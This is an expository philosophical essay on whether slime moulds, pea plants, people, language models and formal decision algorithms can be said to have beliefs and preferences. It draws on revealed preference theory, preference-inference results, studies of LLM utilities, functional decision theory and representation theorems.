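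"Compare" may overstate what happens in the cell. When part of the slime mould touches food, that part contracts faster and more fluid flows towards it. The vein carrying the fluid thickens, so it carries still more. In light, the contractions slow down. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina, Latty et al., 2011) models choices made by this kind of feedback. In the model, commitment to each option grows faster the more there is of it already, and also fades at a constant rate. The feedback strength that most reliably selects the best of two options is not the most reliable for three, so adding an option changes the outcome even though nothing in the model compares the options' values.

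The model explains why a third dish should make some difference, but not why it favoured the dark 3% dish. In the model, each option has a single number for its quality. The slime moulds chose the first two dishes equally often, so those dishes should have the same number, and adding a third should not favour either of them. Something in the slime mould must respond to the decoy being dark, like the dish that gained from it. The experiment therefore shows that the process behind the choices doesn't simply add food and light into one value per dish.

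In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave slime moulds a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find out which of two slot machines pays better while still trying to win. The slime moulds compared the two sides and combined what they found over repeated samples, so they carry some trace of past food that affects where they go next.

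This is still a long way from an evaluation in Hausman's sense. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, defines decision-making as selecting an option based on characteristics the organism can perceive. The definition is deliberately neutral about the mechanism, and the review adds that a slime mould could make most of its decisions just by moving towards or away from a stimulus. By that definition slime moulds decide, and someone who identifies preferences with choices can say that they have preferences that depend on which options are available. But unlike with the diner, we have no independent way to find out what a slime mould believes about those options.

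### Peas that take risks

Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested whether pea plants respond to risk. They grew each plant with its roots split between two pots, according to the University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016). In the first experiment, the plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. The experimenters then gave both pots the same nutrients on average, but kept the level constant in one and varied it in the other.

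They expected the plants to take the risk only when the average was too low to live on. Kacelnik's university illustrates the reasoning with a stranded, penniless traveller who needs $900 to get home. Someone offers her either $800 or a coin toss for $1,000. The coin toss is worth less on average, but it is the only option that could get her home.

As expected, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams of nutrients per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams or more.

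An economist can describe this pattern with a utility function that curves upwards at low levels and flattens out at high ones. Here is an invented example with five nutrient levels:

| Nutrient level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

If the average level is 1, the constant pot has utility 1. A pot that spends half the time at level 0 and half at level 2 has an expected utility of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the plant should favour the variable pot. If the average is 3, the constant pot has utility 7 and a pot that varies equally between 2 and 4 has an expected utility of (4 + 8)/2 = 6, so the plant should favour the constant pot.

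If the second row were labelled "root growth per week" instead of "utility", the calculation would be the same and would predict the same root growth in each pot. A plant whose roots respond to nutrients along this curve will seem to seek risk in poor soil and avoid it in rich soil, although each root reacts only to the nutrients around it and nothing in the plant detects how much nutrient levels vary. Dener and her colleagues acknowledge that such effects may explain some of their results, and that the mechanisms may not have evolved to deal with risk.

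The experiment therefore shows that a theory of risky choice can correctly predict something surprising about plants, which the trivial utility function can't do for Saturn, but it doesn't show that a plant ranks the pots. Kacelnik is happy to model peas as one would model an intelligent agent, but he says he and his colleagues do not conclude that plants are intelligent in the sense used for animals. He also says nobody yet knows how the plants sense variance. Finding a signal in the plant that tracked the variance of each pot and controlled where the roots grew would greatly strengthen the case that an internal state guides the choice.

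### Liking tea, hating tea and reaching for the cup

It can also be hard to tell a preference from a mere response in people. Suppose a woman who is offered tea or coffee always takes tea. We would normally say she likes tea better and chooses what she likes. But perhaps she hates tea and perversely always chooses what she hates. Or she may have no preference and take the tea by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation is enough to determine a person's preferences, even if we look for the simplest explanation of her behaviour. They divide that explanation into two parts. The reward function *R* measures how much she wants each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality, biases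 and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit her if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy she follows.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Take whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Take tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Any reward function fits her policy π if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs π. More observations don't rule out any reward function, because the proof assumes we already know what she would do in every situation.

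Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument is easier to follow with some invented numbers:

1. Suppose that the shortest program for the woman's whole policy π is 1,000 bits long.
2. We can get π from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward function. Suppose the instruction to do so takes 10 bits. Then no pair that fits can be shorter than 990 bits, because adding the instruction would give us a program for π shorter than the shortest.
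3. We can get the reflex pair from π by adding "do this whatever the rewards are, and set them all to 0". If that also takes 10 bits, the reflex pair is at most 1,010 bits long, so it is within 20 bits of the shortest pair possible.
4. The same goes for a pair that gives reward 1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest reward. This is the trick that made Saturn an agent.
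5. Now take the true pair, whatever its length. Reverse all the rewards, and replace the planner with one that treats any reward function as the true planner would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair also gives π. It is only a few bits longer, but it says that she hates everything the true pair says she likes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the reflex pair, which would mean that a preference for simplicity leads us away from the true pair. One of their reasons is that the true planner must include the exact size of each of her biases. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her planner would have to include such details, as well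 as which of her choices are mistakes. People disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if the true pair were the shortest, its reversal would be almost as short, and a helper who acted on the reversal would keep bringing her coffee.

As with Saturn, the lengths depend on the language. The result holds in any language where steps 2 to 5 take only short instructions. A language could be specially designed to express the true pair as a single symbol, but its designer would have to know the true pair already. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the reflex pair takes about as long to run as the policy.

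A functionalist, who holds that mental states are defined by what they do, might object to the second row of the table. If a state makes the woman order tea, walk an extra mile for it and complain when it runs out, then it is a liking for tea, and "perverse hatred" is a bad name for it. This seems right about someone who reverses everything, but many people act against their preferences only some of the time. A smoker may wish she didn't smoke, for example, and we need to know which of her choices show what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann would add that the functionalist is relying on an assumption about how likings work, which nobody could learn from the behaviour alone. They call such assumptions normative, and think that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

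Revealed preference theory makes one of these assumptions, that people choose what they prefer. This puts the tea-drinker in the first row by definition. It also means that the smoker prefers smoking and can't be mistaken about how to get what she wants. This may not matter to someone who only needs to predict cigarette sales.

Another way to choose between the pairs is to look at how a system works. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were better. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites. But suppose we can read the program that controls Alice. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above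 one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win.

This supports Dietrich and List's view that there is something to discover behind a choice. But it works only if we can tell what the parts of the program stand for, and in a brain they aren't labelled, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out.

### What a still block wants

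The poker example starts with a player whose actions are already separated from the rest of the world. In *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, Oesterheld (2015) asks what any physical object wants, without first deciding which objects are agents. He wanted a version of utilitarianism that adds up the preferences of everything. Whether preferences create moral claims is a separate question.

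His model world is a cellular automaton. This is a set of cells, each in one of a few states, which all change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. An object is any pattern on a finite set of cells. A utility function *u* gives a number to each possible history of the whole world. The probability that *u* is the utility function of an object *s*, which exists at a certain time, follows from Bayes' rule:

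P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

P(*u*) is the probability of the utility function before we look at the object, and is higher for simple functions. P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise *u* would have put this object there. P(*s*) is the average of P(*s* | *u*) over all utility functions, weighted by P(*u*). Oesterheld doesn't believe that anyone chose the object, but he treats "what is this thing's goal?" as the same question as "what was it chosen for?" because the second is easier to turn into probabilities. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, he fixes the planner as rational and infers only the rewards.

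The formula rightly gives no support to some of the goals that people have suggested for Saturn. Oesterheld doesn't conclude that objects want disorder just because it usually increases around them, since it would increase with almost anything in their place. Similarly, the fact that Saturn obeys the law of gravity is no evidence that it wants the law to hold, because someone with that goal would have had no reason to choose Saturn over a cloud of gas or an empty region, which obey the law too.

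Oesterheld expects the formula to favour constant utility functions for an inert body. These rate every history equally, so they express no preference. We can check this with a block, a square of four live cells in the Game of Life. Each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell has more than two, so the block never changes unless something disturbs it.

Put the block in the middle of a patch of 16 cells. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns for the patch. A chooser who doesn't care might pick any of them with equal probability, so he picks the block with a probability of 1/65,536. A chooser who wants exactly this pattern is certain to pick it. But his utility function has to describe the pattern. If the description takes 10 extra bits, because a square in the middle is easy to describe, his utility function starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the constant one. The odds that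 the block wants to be just as it is, rather than not caring, are then

(1/1,024) / (1/65,536) = 64 to 1

A messy pattern with no short description would need all 16 bits, and the odds would be even. On these assumptions, the formula implies that tidy objects, including planets, want to be as they are.

Small changes in the assumptions remove this result. The utility function must also specify where and when the pattern should appear, and if that takes another six bits, the odds for the block become even. The same happens if a chooser who doesn't care is more likely to pick simple patterns than messy ones, and picks the block with a probability of 1/1,024. Oesterheld doesn't fix these probabilities, so his formula gives no definite value for an inert body. He acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that nobody can compute it to find out. This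 is a real danger because any set of cells counts as an object, and our patch of 16 cells alone contains 65,535 of them.

The formula also cannot represent the hypothesis that nobody chose the object. The block is there because of the rule and the previous state of the world, just as Saturn is there because of gravity and a disc of gas and dust. To use the formula, we have to describe this as a choice by someone who doesn't care, and the calculation shows how much the result then depends on what we imagine such a person would do.

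### Asking a language model what it prefers

Language models can provide more evidence of preference than blocks do, because they answer questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made a range of models choose which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving some money or saving a child's life. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers.

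They allowed for answers that vary. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. It follows that it should choose A over C 98% of the time, and if it does so only 60% of the time, these utilities are wrong. With hundreds of outcomes there are far more comparisons than utilities, so a good fit isn't guaranteed as it is for Saturn.

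Larger models fitted better. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and their preferences between gambles came closer to the expected utilities. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the larger models' activations, which suggests that these models' internal states track the utilities. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

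Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that surveys of this kind measure anything stable. They examined claims that a model shares a particular culture's values. They found that changes in question format, which shouldn't matter, could greatly change the answers, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others. They also retested the finding about lives in different countries. When they let the model give a neutral answer, they found mostly indifference instead of the apparent ranking.

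The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a model picks the first option whenever it has no view. If we ask in both orders and take the average, it chooses each option half the time, and the formula correctly treats it as indifferent. But if it also leans slightly towards Japan, repeating a forced choice many times can turn that lean into a large ratio between the values it seems to place on lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that answers to one kind of question form a coherent pattern, which is more coherent in larger models, while Khan and colleagues have good evidence that the pattern may not carry over to another kind of question. If someone has a preference only when you ask in a certain way, it is unlikely to be the state behind her choices, though people's answers to surveys also depend on the wording.

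We can also compare what models say they prefer with what they do. Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked four models to choose between general principles, and then in concrete situations where the same principles applied. A minor change in the prompt often reversed the choice. This is a limited test of what models do, since they only wrote about situations in both parts.

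In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) let models move around a virtual environment and pick topics of conversation. They also rewarded or penalised some of the choices. The models' stated preferences correlated reliably with what they did, though more so for some models and conditions than for others. But their answers to a questionnaire about their own welfare changed when the experimenters reworded the prompts.

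The correlation between the model's words and actions is better evidence than either would be alone, because a single state that ranks the topics would explain both. But training could also have produced them separately, since a model that has learned from human writing how a curious assistant talks has probably also learned what such an assistant does. Making the model lose points, take extra steps or do tedious work to read about a topic helps distinguish these explanations. A model that is only imitating a curious assistant has no particular reason to stop at one level of penalty rather than another, whereas a model that prefers a topic should accept a small penalty and refuse a large one, and should stop at about the same point whichever kind of penalty it faces.

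When a model's words and actions disagree, we face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. The model may prefer what it said it preferred but be bad at getting it, or it may prefer what it chose but be bad at describing itself. Researchers can look inside the model, as we could look inside Alice's program. If they weaken the activations that predict its stated preference and its choices don't change, those activations were only helping to produce its statements.

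## Whether a formal decision algorithm has beliefs and preferences

The designer of a decision algorithm can write out every step of it, whereas researchers have to search for the states that guide a language model. The designer often labels one part "belief" and another "utility". To judge whether those labels are accurate, we need to know what they apply to, because "decision algorithm" can mean a mathematical function, a written program or a machine that runs one.

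### A function, a program and a machine

Suppose the walker from the umbrella example wants a device by her front door to decide for her. Her utilities are 0.8 for carrying the umbrella, 1 for a dry walk without it and 0 for a soaking, so the device should offer the umbrella if the chance of rain is at least 0.2 and otherwise keep it locked away. This rule is a mathematical function from forecasts to actions, and many programs compute it. One of them, the table program, stores her utilities, calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the higher value. Another, the threshold program, only checks whether the forecast is at least 0.2.

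Suppose a machine by the door runs a program that unlocks the umbrella stand when rain is forecast. If anything here believes that it will rain, it is the machine, because the forecast changes its state and the new state unlocks the stand. The function that the machine computes is a mathematical object, so it can't change in response to a forecast. The program is a text, and a printed copy in a drawer doesn't expect rain.

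Decision theorists often use "decision algorithm" to mean a function. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent's decision process as an implementation of a fixed function that takes a set of beliefs and goals and selects an action. On this description, the beliefs and goals are inputs, so the function has them only in the sense that addition has the numbers we add.

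Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a person could follow such a decision rule by hand. For example, a clerk in an insurance office might apply it to probabilities that head office sends her. She could carry out the algorithm perfectly even if she thought the probabilities were absurd, so running a decision algorithm on some probabilities doesn't make them a person's credences. Perhaps the firm believes them, but that would depend on what else it does with them, such as setting money aside for floods.

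### Taking the names away

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave their procedures names like UNDERSTAND and then took the names seriously. He called these names wishful mnemonics. He advised programmers to rename such a procedure G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

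If we rename everything in the table program, we can still work out what most of it does. One number rises when the forecast gets worse, and the program uses it to weight what each option yields in one kind of weather, just as an expected utility calculation uses a credence in rain. The threshold program contains only the constant 0.2. Its author might have called this NUISANCE_OF_UMBRELLA or TOLERANCE_OF_RAIN, and the rest of the program gives us no reason to prefer either name.

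AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a more ambitious case. It takes actions and receives observations, along with a number called a reward. At each step it does the following:

1. It considers every computer program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits.
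3. For each plan of action, it averages the total future reward that these programs predict, using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, and then starts again.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their normalized weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program predicts a reward for going left and the longer one predicts an equal reward for going right, AIXI goes left.

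The weights AIXI gives to programs behave like credences, because they depend on the evidence and help determine the action. It is harder to find a preference about the world, because AIXI ranks futures only by total reward, and reward is one of its own inputs. No machine can run AIXI, because there is no general way to work out which of the infinitely many programs fit the evidence. AIXI is therefore a mathematical function and can't have beliefs itself, though a machine that approximated it could.

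A logical inductor has something like beliefs but no preferences. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues designed it in 2016 to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. As *Math for AI safety* explains, it sets a daily price for each claim, as if the claim were a stock, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. We can think of each share as paying a dollar if the claim is true. The prices must prevent any trader who calculates reasonably fast and can lose only a limited amount from making unlimited profits. For example, if such traders can detect no pattern in the distant digits of pi, the price of a claim that one of those digits is 7 should settle near 10 cents.

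A price of 10 cents works much like a credence of 0.1. But the inductor doesn't choose between outcomes, and its traders don't want money. "Trader" and "profit" are names for parts of a calculation, and McDermott would have us rename those too.

We can't tell from the mathematical form of part of an algorithm whether that part is a belief or a preference. *Math for AI safety* describes active inference, a tradition in neuroscience that represents a goal as a probability distribution over observations. Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives being warm a probability of 0.9 and being cold 0.1. If "surprise" is minus the logarithm of the probability, being warm carries 0.15 bits of surprise and being cold 3.32. The creature has an 80% chance of being warm with a coat and a 30% chance without one, so it expects 0.79 bits of surprise with the coat and 2.37 without, and it puts the coat on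 to keep expected surprise low.

This is the same as maximising expected utility, with the logarithm of the goal probability as the utility, except for an extra term that rewards gathering information. The distribution is a goal because the creature keeps it fixed and changes its surroundings to match, as Anscombe's shopper does with his list. If the creature instead revised the distribution whenever it felt cold, the distribution would be a prediction.

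### From preferences to numbers

Representation theorems seem to make names unnecessary, since they derive numbers for belief and desire from an agent's preferences. In 1926, Ramsey showed how to begin without assuming any probabilities. Suppose a woman prefers cake to bread, and cares how a coin lands only because of what she will get. If she is indifferent between getting cake on heads and bread on tails, and getting them the other way round, her credence in heads must be 0.5, because otherwise she would want the cake on the likelier side. Ramsey could then use the coin to measure how far apart her utilities are, and use the utilities to measure her other credences.

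Von Neumann and Morgenstern started instead from lotteries whose probabilities are given. Their theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in the probabilities don't abruptly reverse her preferences.
- **Independence:** if we mix two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, she ranks the mixtures as she ranked the originals.

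If her preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. But because the probabilities are given, the theorem implies nothing about what she believes.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if a ball drawn from ten is one of three red ones. If she thinks each ball is equally likely to be drawn, her credence in rain is 0.3. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, which require infinitely many states, exactly one probability function fits them all in this way.

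Philosophers disagree about what the number 0.3 describes. Some hold that it is just a device for talking about her preferences, a view that *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) calls constructivism. Realists hold that it stands for a psychological state that helps explain her preferences.

Savage's theorem doesn't assign the threshold program any particular utilities. The theorem requires preferences between a vast range of acts, but the program chooses between only two, and many different combinations of utilities would make 0.2 the right threshold. So the theorem doesn't support the conclusion a constructivist might draw, that the two umbrella programs have the same credences and utilities because they always make the same choice.

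Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can neither establish what credences and utilities are nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, makes the related point that the theorems don't guarantee that the probability function they construct matches the agent's degrees of belief. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely things are but is indifferent to everything. If credences were patterns in preferences, he couldn't have credences. A constructivist could reply that the monk would have preferences if he left the monastery. That reply doesn't work for a logical inductor, which also lacks preferences but has no other life in which it would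 have them.

### Rain at 3.7

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences don't even determine whether credences are probabilities. Zynda replaces every probability P with 9P + 1, so the walker's credence of 0.3 in rain becomes 3.7, and her credence of 0.7 in dry weather becomes 7.3. The new scale runs from 1 to 10, but these two credences add up to 11 instead of 10, so they don't obey the laws of probability even on a stretched scale.

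With the old rule, the new numbers could change her choices. If the umbrella had utility 0.68, for example, she should leave it at home, because 0.68 is less than 0.7. Using 3.7 and 7.3 as the weights, the umbrella would get 7.48 and leaving it 7.3. So we also change the rule. In each kind of weather, multiply the utility by the new number and then subtract the utility once. For her actual utilities this gives

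take the umbrella: (3.7 × 0.8 − 0.8) + (7.3 × 0.8 − 0.8) = 7.2

leave it: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 1 − 1) = 6.3

These are nine times the original 0.8 and 0.7. The same is true of every other act, because subtracting the utility cancels the added 1 and leaves 9 × P × utility. So every choice stays the same.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds four more ways to do this. Here they are with the walker's numbers.

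| Number used for each kind of weather | Rain | Dry | Take umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10P | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 9P + 1 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 to the power P | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Square root of P | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A different probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the fourth row, the rule raises each number to the power of the utility and multiplies the results. In the fifth row, the walker is more confident of dry weather but also cautious, so she squares her confidence before using it. In the last row, she thinks it will probably rain, but her utilities depend on the weather. She cares half as much about what happens to her in the rain and 1.75 times as much about what happens in dry weather.

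Hájek's reply to Zynda, which he called flat-footed, was that a rational person's credences must obey the laws of probability, and 9P + 1 breaks them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* objects that this assumes there is only one correct way to represent credences with numbers. A credence is not itself a number, and is probably a pattern of connections in the brain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also suggests that keeping credences between 0 and 1 may be a convention, since we could have chosen another range.

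Realists can therefore accept some of the rows as different ways of saying the same thing. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes numerical realists, who accept only the first row, from scalar realists, who treat the first two as equivalent. It prefers structural realism, which treats the first four as equivalent. Constructivists treat all six as equivalent. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* leans towards an intermediate position, on which the walker's judgement that rain is less likely than dry weather is psychologically real, while the exact numbers are a device for describing such comparisons.

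We can test the structural realist's grouping on programs because we can change their parts. Suppose one program stores 0.3, and another stores 3.7 and uses the adjusted rule. Any change to the first has an exact counterpart in the second. For instance, raising 0.3 to 0.5 has the same effect as raising 3.7 to 5.5. It would be odd to say that only one program has a credence in rain, or that their credences differ.

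The programs in the last two rows can choose differently from the first when we change one of their parts. If we give the program in the last row the utilities of a neighbour who finds umbrellas more of a nuisance, it values carrying one at 0.6. These utilities don't depend on the weather. The program now takes the umbrella, because it gives rain a credence of 0.6 and so values leaving the umbrella at only 0.4. The standard program, with the same new utilities, leaves it. If we remove the caution from the program in the fifth row, it leaves the umbrella, because 0.84 is more than 0.8. So the six programs didn't all have the same credences, although they made the same choices. Nobody can yet exchange a person's utilities for her neighbour's, so the constructivist has a better case about people than about programs.

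### Where the preference is

Even when we know every part of a system, we may disagree about which part is the preference. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a diner who slightly favours eggplant over Xi'an noodles. When she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, she is drawn to the Xi'an noodles. She has reacted to a decoy, as the slime mould did.

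Andrew Howes and colleagues explain such reversals with a model in which the diner has a fixed ranking but can observe it only through noise. Seeing that Xi'an noodles clearly beat another dish gives her some evidence that they rank high. Aronowitz adapts an idea from Thomas Icard to produce a rival account with the same mathematics. In this account, the diner's preference is her tendency to draw these noisy samples, and there need not be a ranking behind them. Icard compares this to a Galton box, where balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell shape, although nothing in the box represents a bell curve.

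Both accounts predict the same choices, but they differ on how the diner is rational. If her preference is the hidden ranking, it is consistent, but her choices sometimes fail to reflect it. If her preference is the tendency, her choices always reflect it, but it isn't a consistent ranking. Aronowitz argues that decision theory can't settle which account is right, because its ideal agents are defined without inner workings, and the arguments for the theory would be just as good whatever was inside those agents. Brain scans alone can't settle it either, because the theory doesn't specify what a preference would look like in a brain.

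It is easier to decide what counts as a preference in some programs than in others. If a program stores a list that ranks eggplant above noodles, and its choices match the list more closely when it reads the list more carefully, it makes sense to call the list its preference. A program built like a Galton box has no list, so "preference" can only refer to its tendency. Aronowitz expects people to fall between these cases, where simplicity doesn't favour either account.

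### Rocks and calculators

So far we have assumed that we know which program a machine is running. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we can interpret even a rock as running any simple program we like. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice during, say, four minutes. Call its states in those minutes 1, 2, 3 and 4.
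2. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B.
3. Define A as "the rock is in state 1 or 3" and B as "the rock is in state 2 or 4".
4. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, so it has run the program.

As with Saturn's utility function, whoever describes the rock chooses the labels to fit what happened. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that whether a system runs a program also depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. The machine by the door offers the umbrella at a forecast of 0.3, but would have kept it locked away at 0.1. Putnam's labels don't specify what the rock would have done with a different forecast.

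Chalmers found that this condition wasn't enough for the simplest programs, which take no input, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it. He therefore also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the machine, and those parts to affect one another as the program prescribes. The table program has a number for the forecast and others for the utilities. The rock has no part that stands for the umbrella's utility and would change what the rest of the rock does if we altered it. Chalmers accepts that a machine can run several programs at once, but denies that it runs every program.

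This question matters for functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a guide to rational choice. Suppose you and a twin who reasons exactly as you do sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns you an extra $1,000 whatever your twin does, so under causal decision theory you should defect. Under functional decision theory you should cooperate, because you and your twin are computing the same function, which can have only one output.

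Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. A shared color is different, because if both calculators happen to be pink, making one green would leave the other pink.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) replies with his own example of two calculators. One is ordinary. The other, from a foreign land, is identical except that it shows a minus sign when we would expect none and omits it when we would expect one, so it displays 6288 + 1048 as −7336. It may calculate the sum and then reverse the sign, in which case it runs a different algorithm. Or people in that land may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the algorithm is the same. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which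 is right. If so, there is no fact about whether your twin is running your algorithm, and functional decision theory doesn't tell you what to do.

Defenders of the theory replied in the comments on his essay. One pointed out that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns each one's answers into the other's. It doesn't matter if you say "two-box" and a simulation of you says "deux boîtes", provided that we can match each output with its consequences. This seems right about the calculators, since anyone who knows the translation can work out either display from the other. In the twins' case, one output moves the money and the other doesn't, so we can't swap "cooperate" and "defect" when we describe them.

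MacAskill has another objection that this doesn't answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, so part of the American economy might happen to run the same algorithm as you. You would then have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice. A defender agreed that a successful account must avoid this result, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also argued that other people need one. For instance, anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs has to say which ones it performs.

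Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock, and perhaps most accidental matches with the economy, but they aren't enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory also has to cover predictors who work from a rough model of you. MacAskill says the same problem arises for similar algorithms. His calculator example doesn't refute the theory, but its defenders still need to explain when one process depends on another in the way the theory requires.

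The theory doesn't settle whether the twins have beliefs either. Two machines by two front doors, one running the table program and the other the threshold program, compute the same function from forecasts to actions. Their difference in design doesn't matter for predicting one from the other, but it does matter if we want to know whether either of them prefers staying dry.

### A test for programs

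We can say that a belief or preference exists in a reliable sense if some state of the machine meets three conditions:

1. **It survives redescription.** If we rename the parts or change the scale of the numbers, some state still plays the same role.
2. **It causes the choice.** Changing that state, and nothing else, can change what the machine does.
3. **It predicts the effects of interventions.** By calling it a belief or preference, we can work out what the machine will do after changes that we didn't use in choosing the description.

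In a machine running the table program, the stored utilities count as preferences. If we lower the umbrella's utility to 0.6, we can predict that the machine will leave it behind when the forecast chance of rain is 0.3. If we add a raincoat with utility 0.7 in the rain and 0.9 in dry weather, its expected utility at that forecast is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.84, so the machine should now choose it over the umbrella. The number for rain also counts as a belief, though a very limited one, because the machine uses it only to choose what to wear or carry.

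The threshold program also has a number for rain that controls its choice. But its other number, 0.2, does not qualify as a preference. If we raise it to 0.4, we could equally say that umbrellas have become more of a nuisance (utility 0.6), that getting wet has become less unpleasant (utility 0.5), or that the machine now believes rain is only half as likely as the forecast suggests. All three descriptions give a threshold of 0.4, and none corresponds to a separate part of the program. We also can't use the threshold to predict what the machine would do about a raincoat. The preference for staying dry belongs to the woman who chose the threshold.

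A program may lack an explicit table and still do better than this. *Math for AI safety* describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, when a hidden condition determines which one works. Experimenters set the probability of the condition themselves and watch for the point at which the agent switches. Suppose treatment A can work only if the patient has the condition, treatment B only if she doesn't, and the agent switches from B to A when the probability reaches 0.4. If it wants cures, it must rate both treatments equally at that point:

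0.4 × (A's success rate with the condition) = 0.6 × (B's success rate without it)

The agent is therefore acting as if A, where it can work, succeeds 1.5 times as often as B does where B can.

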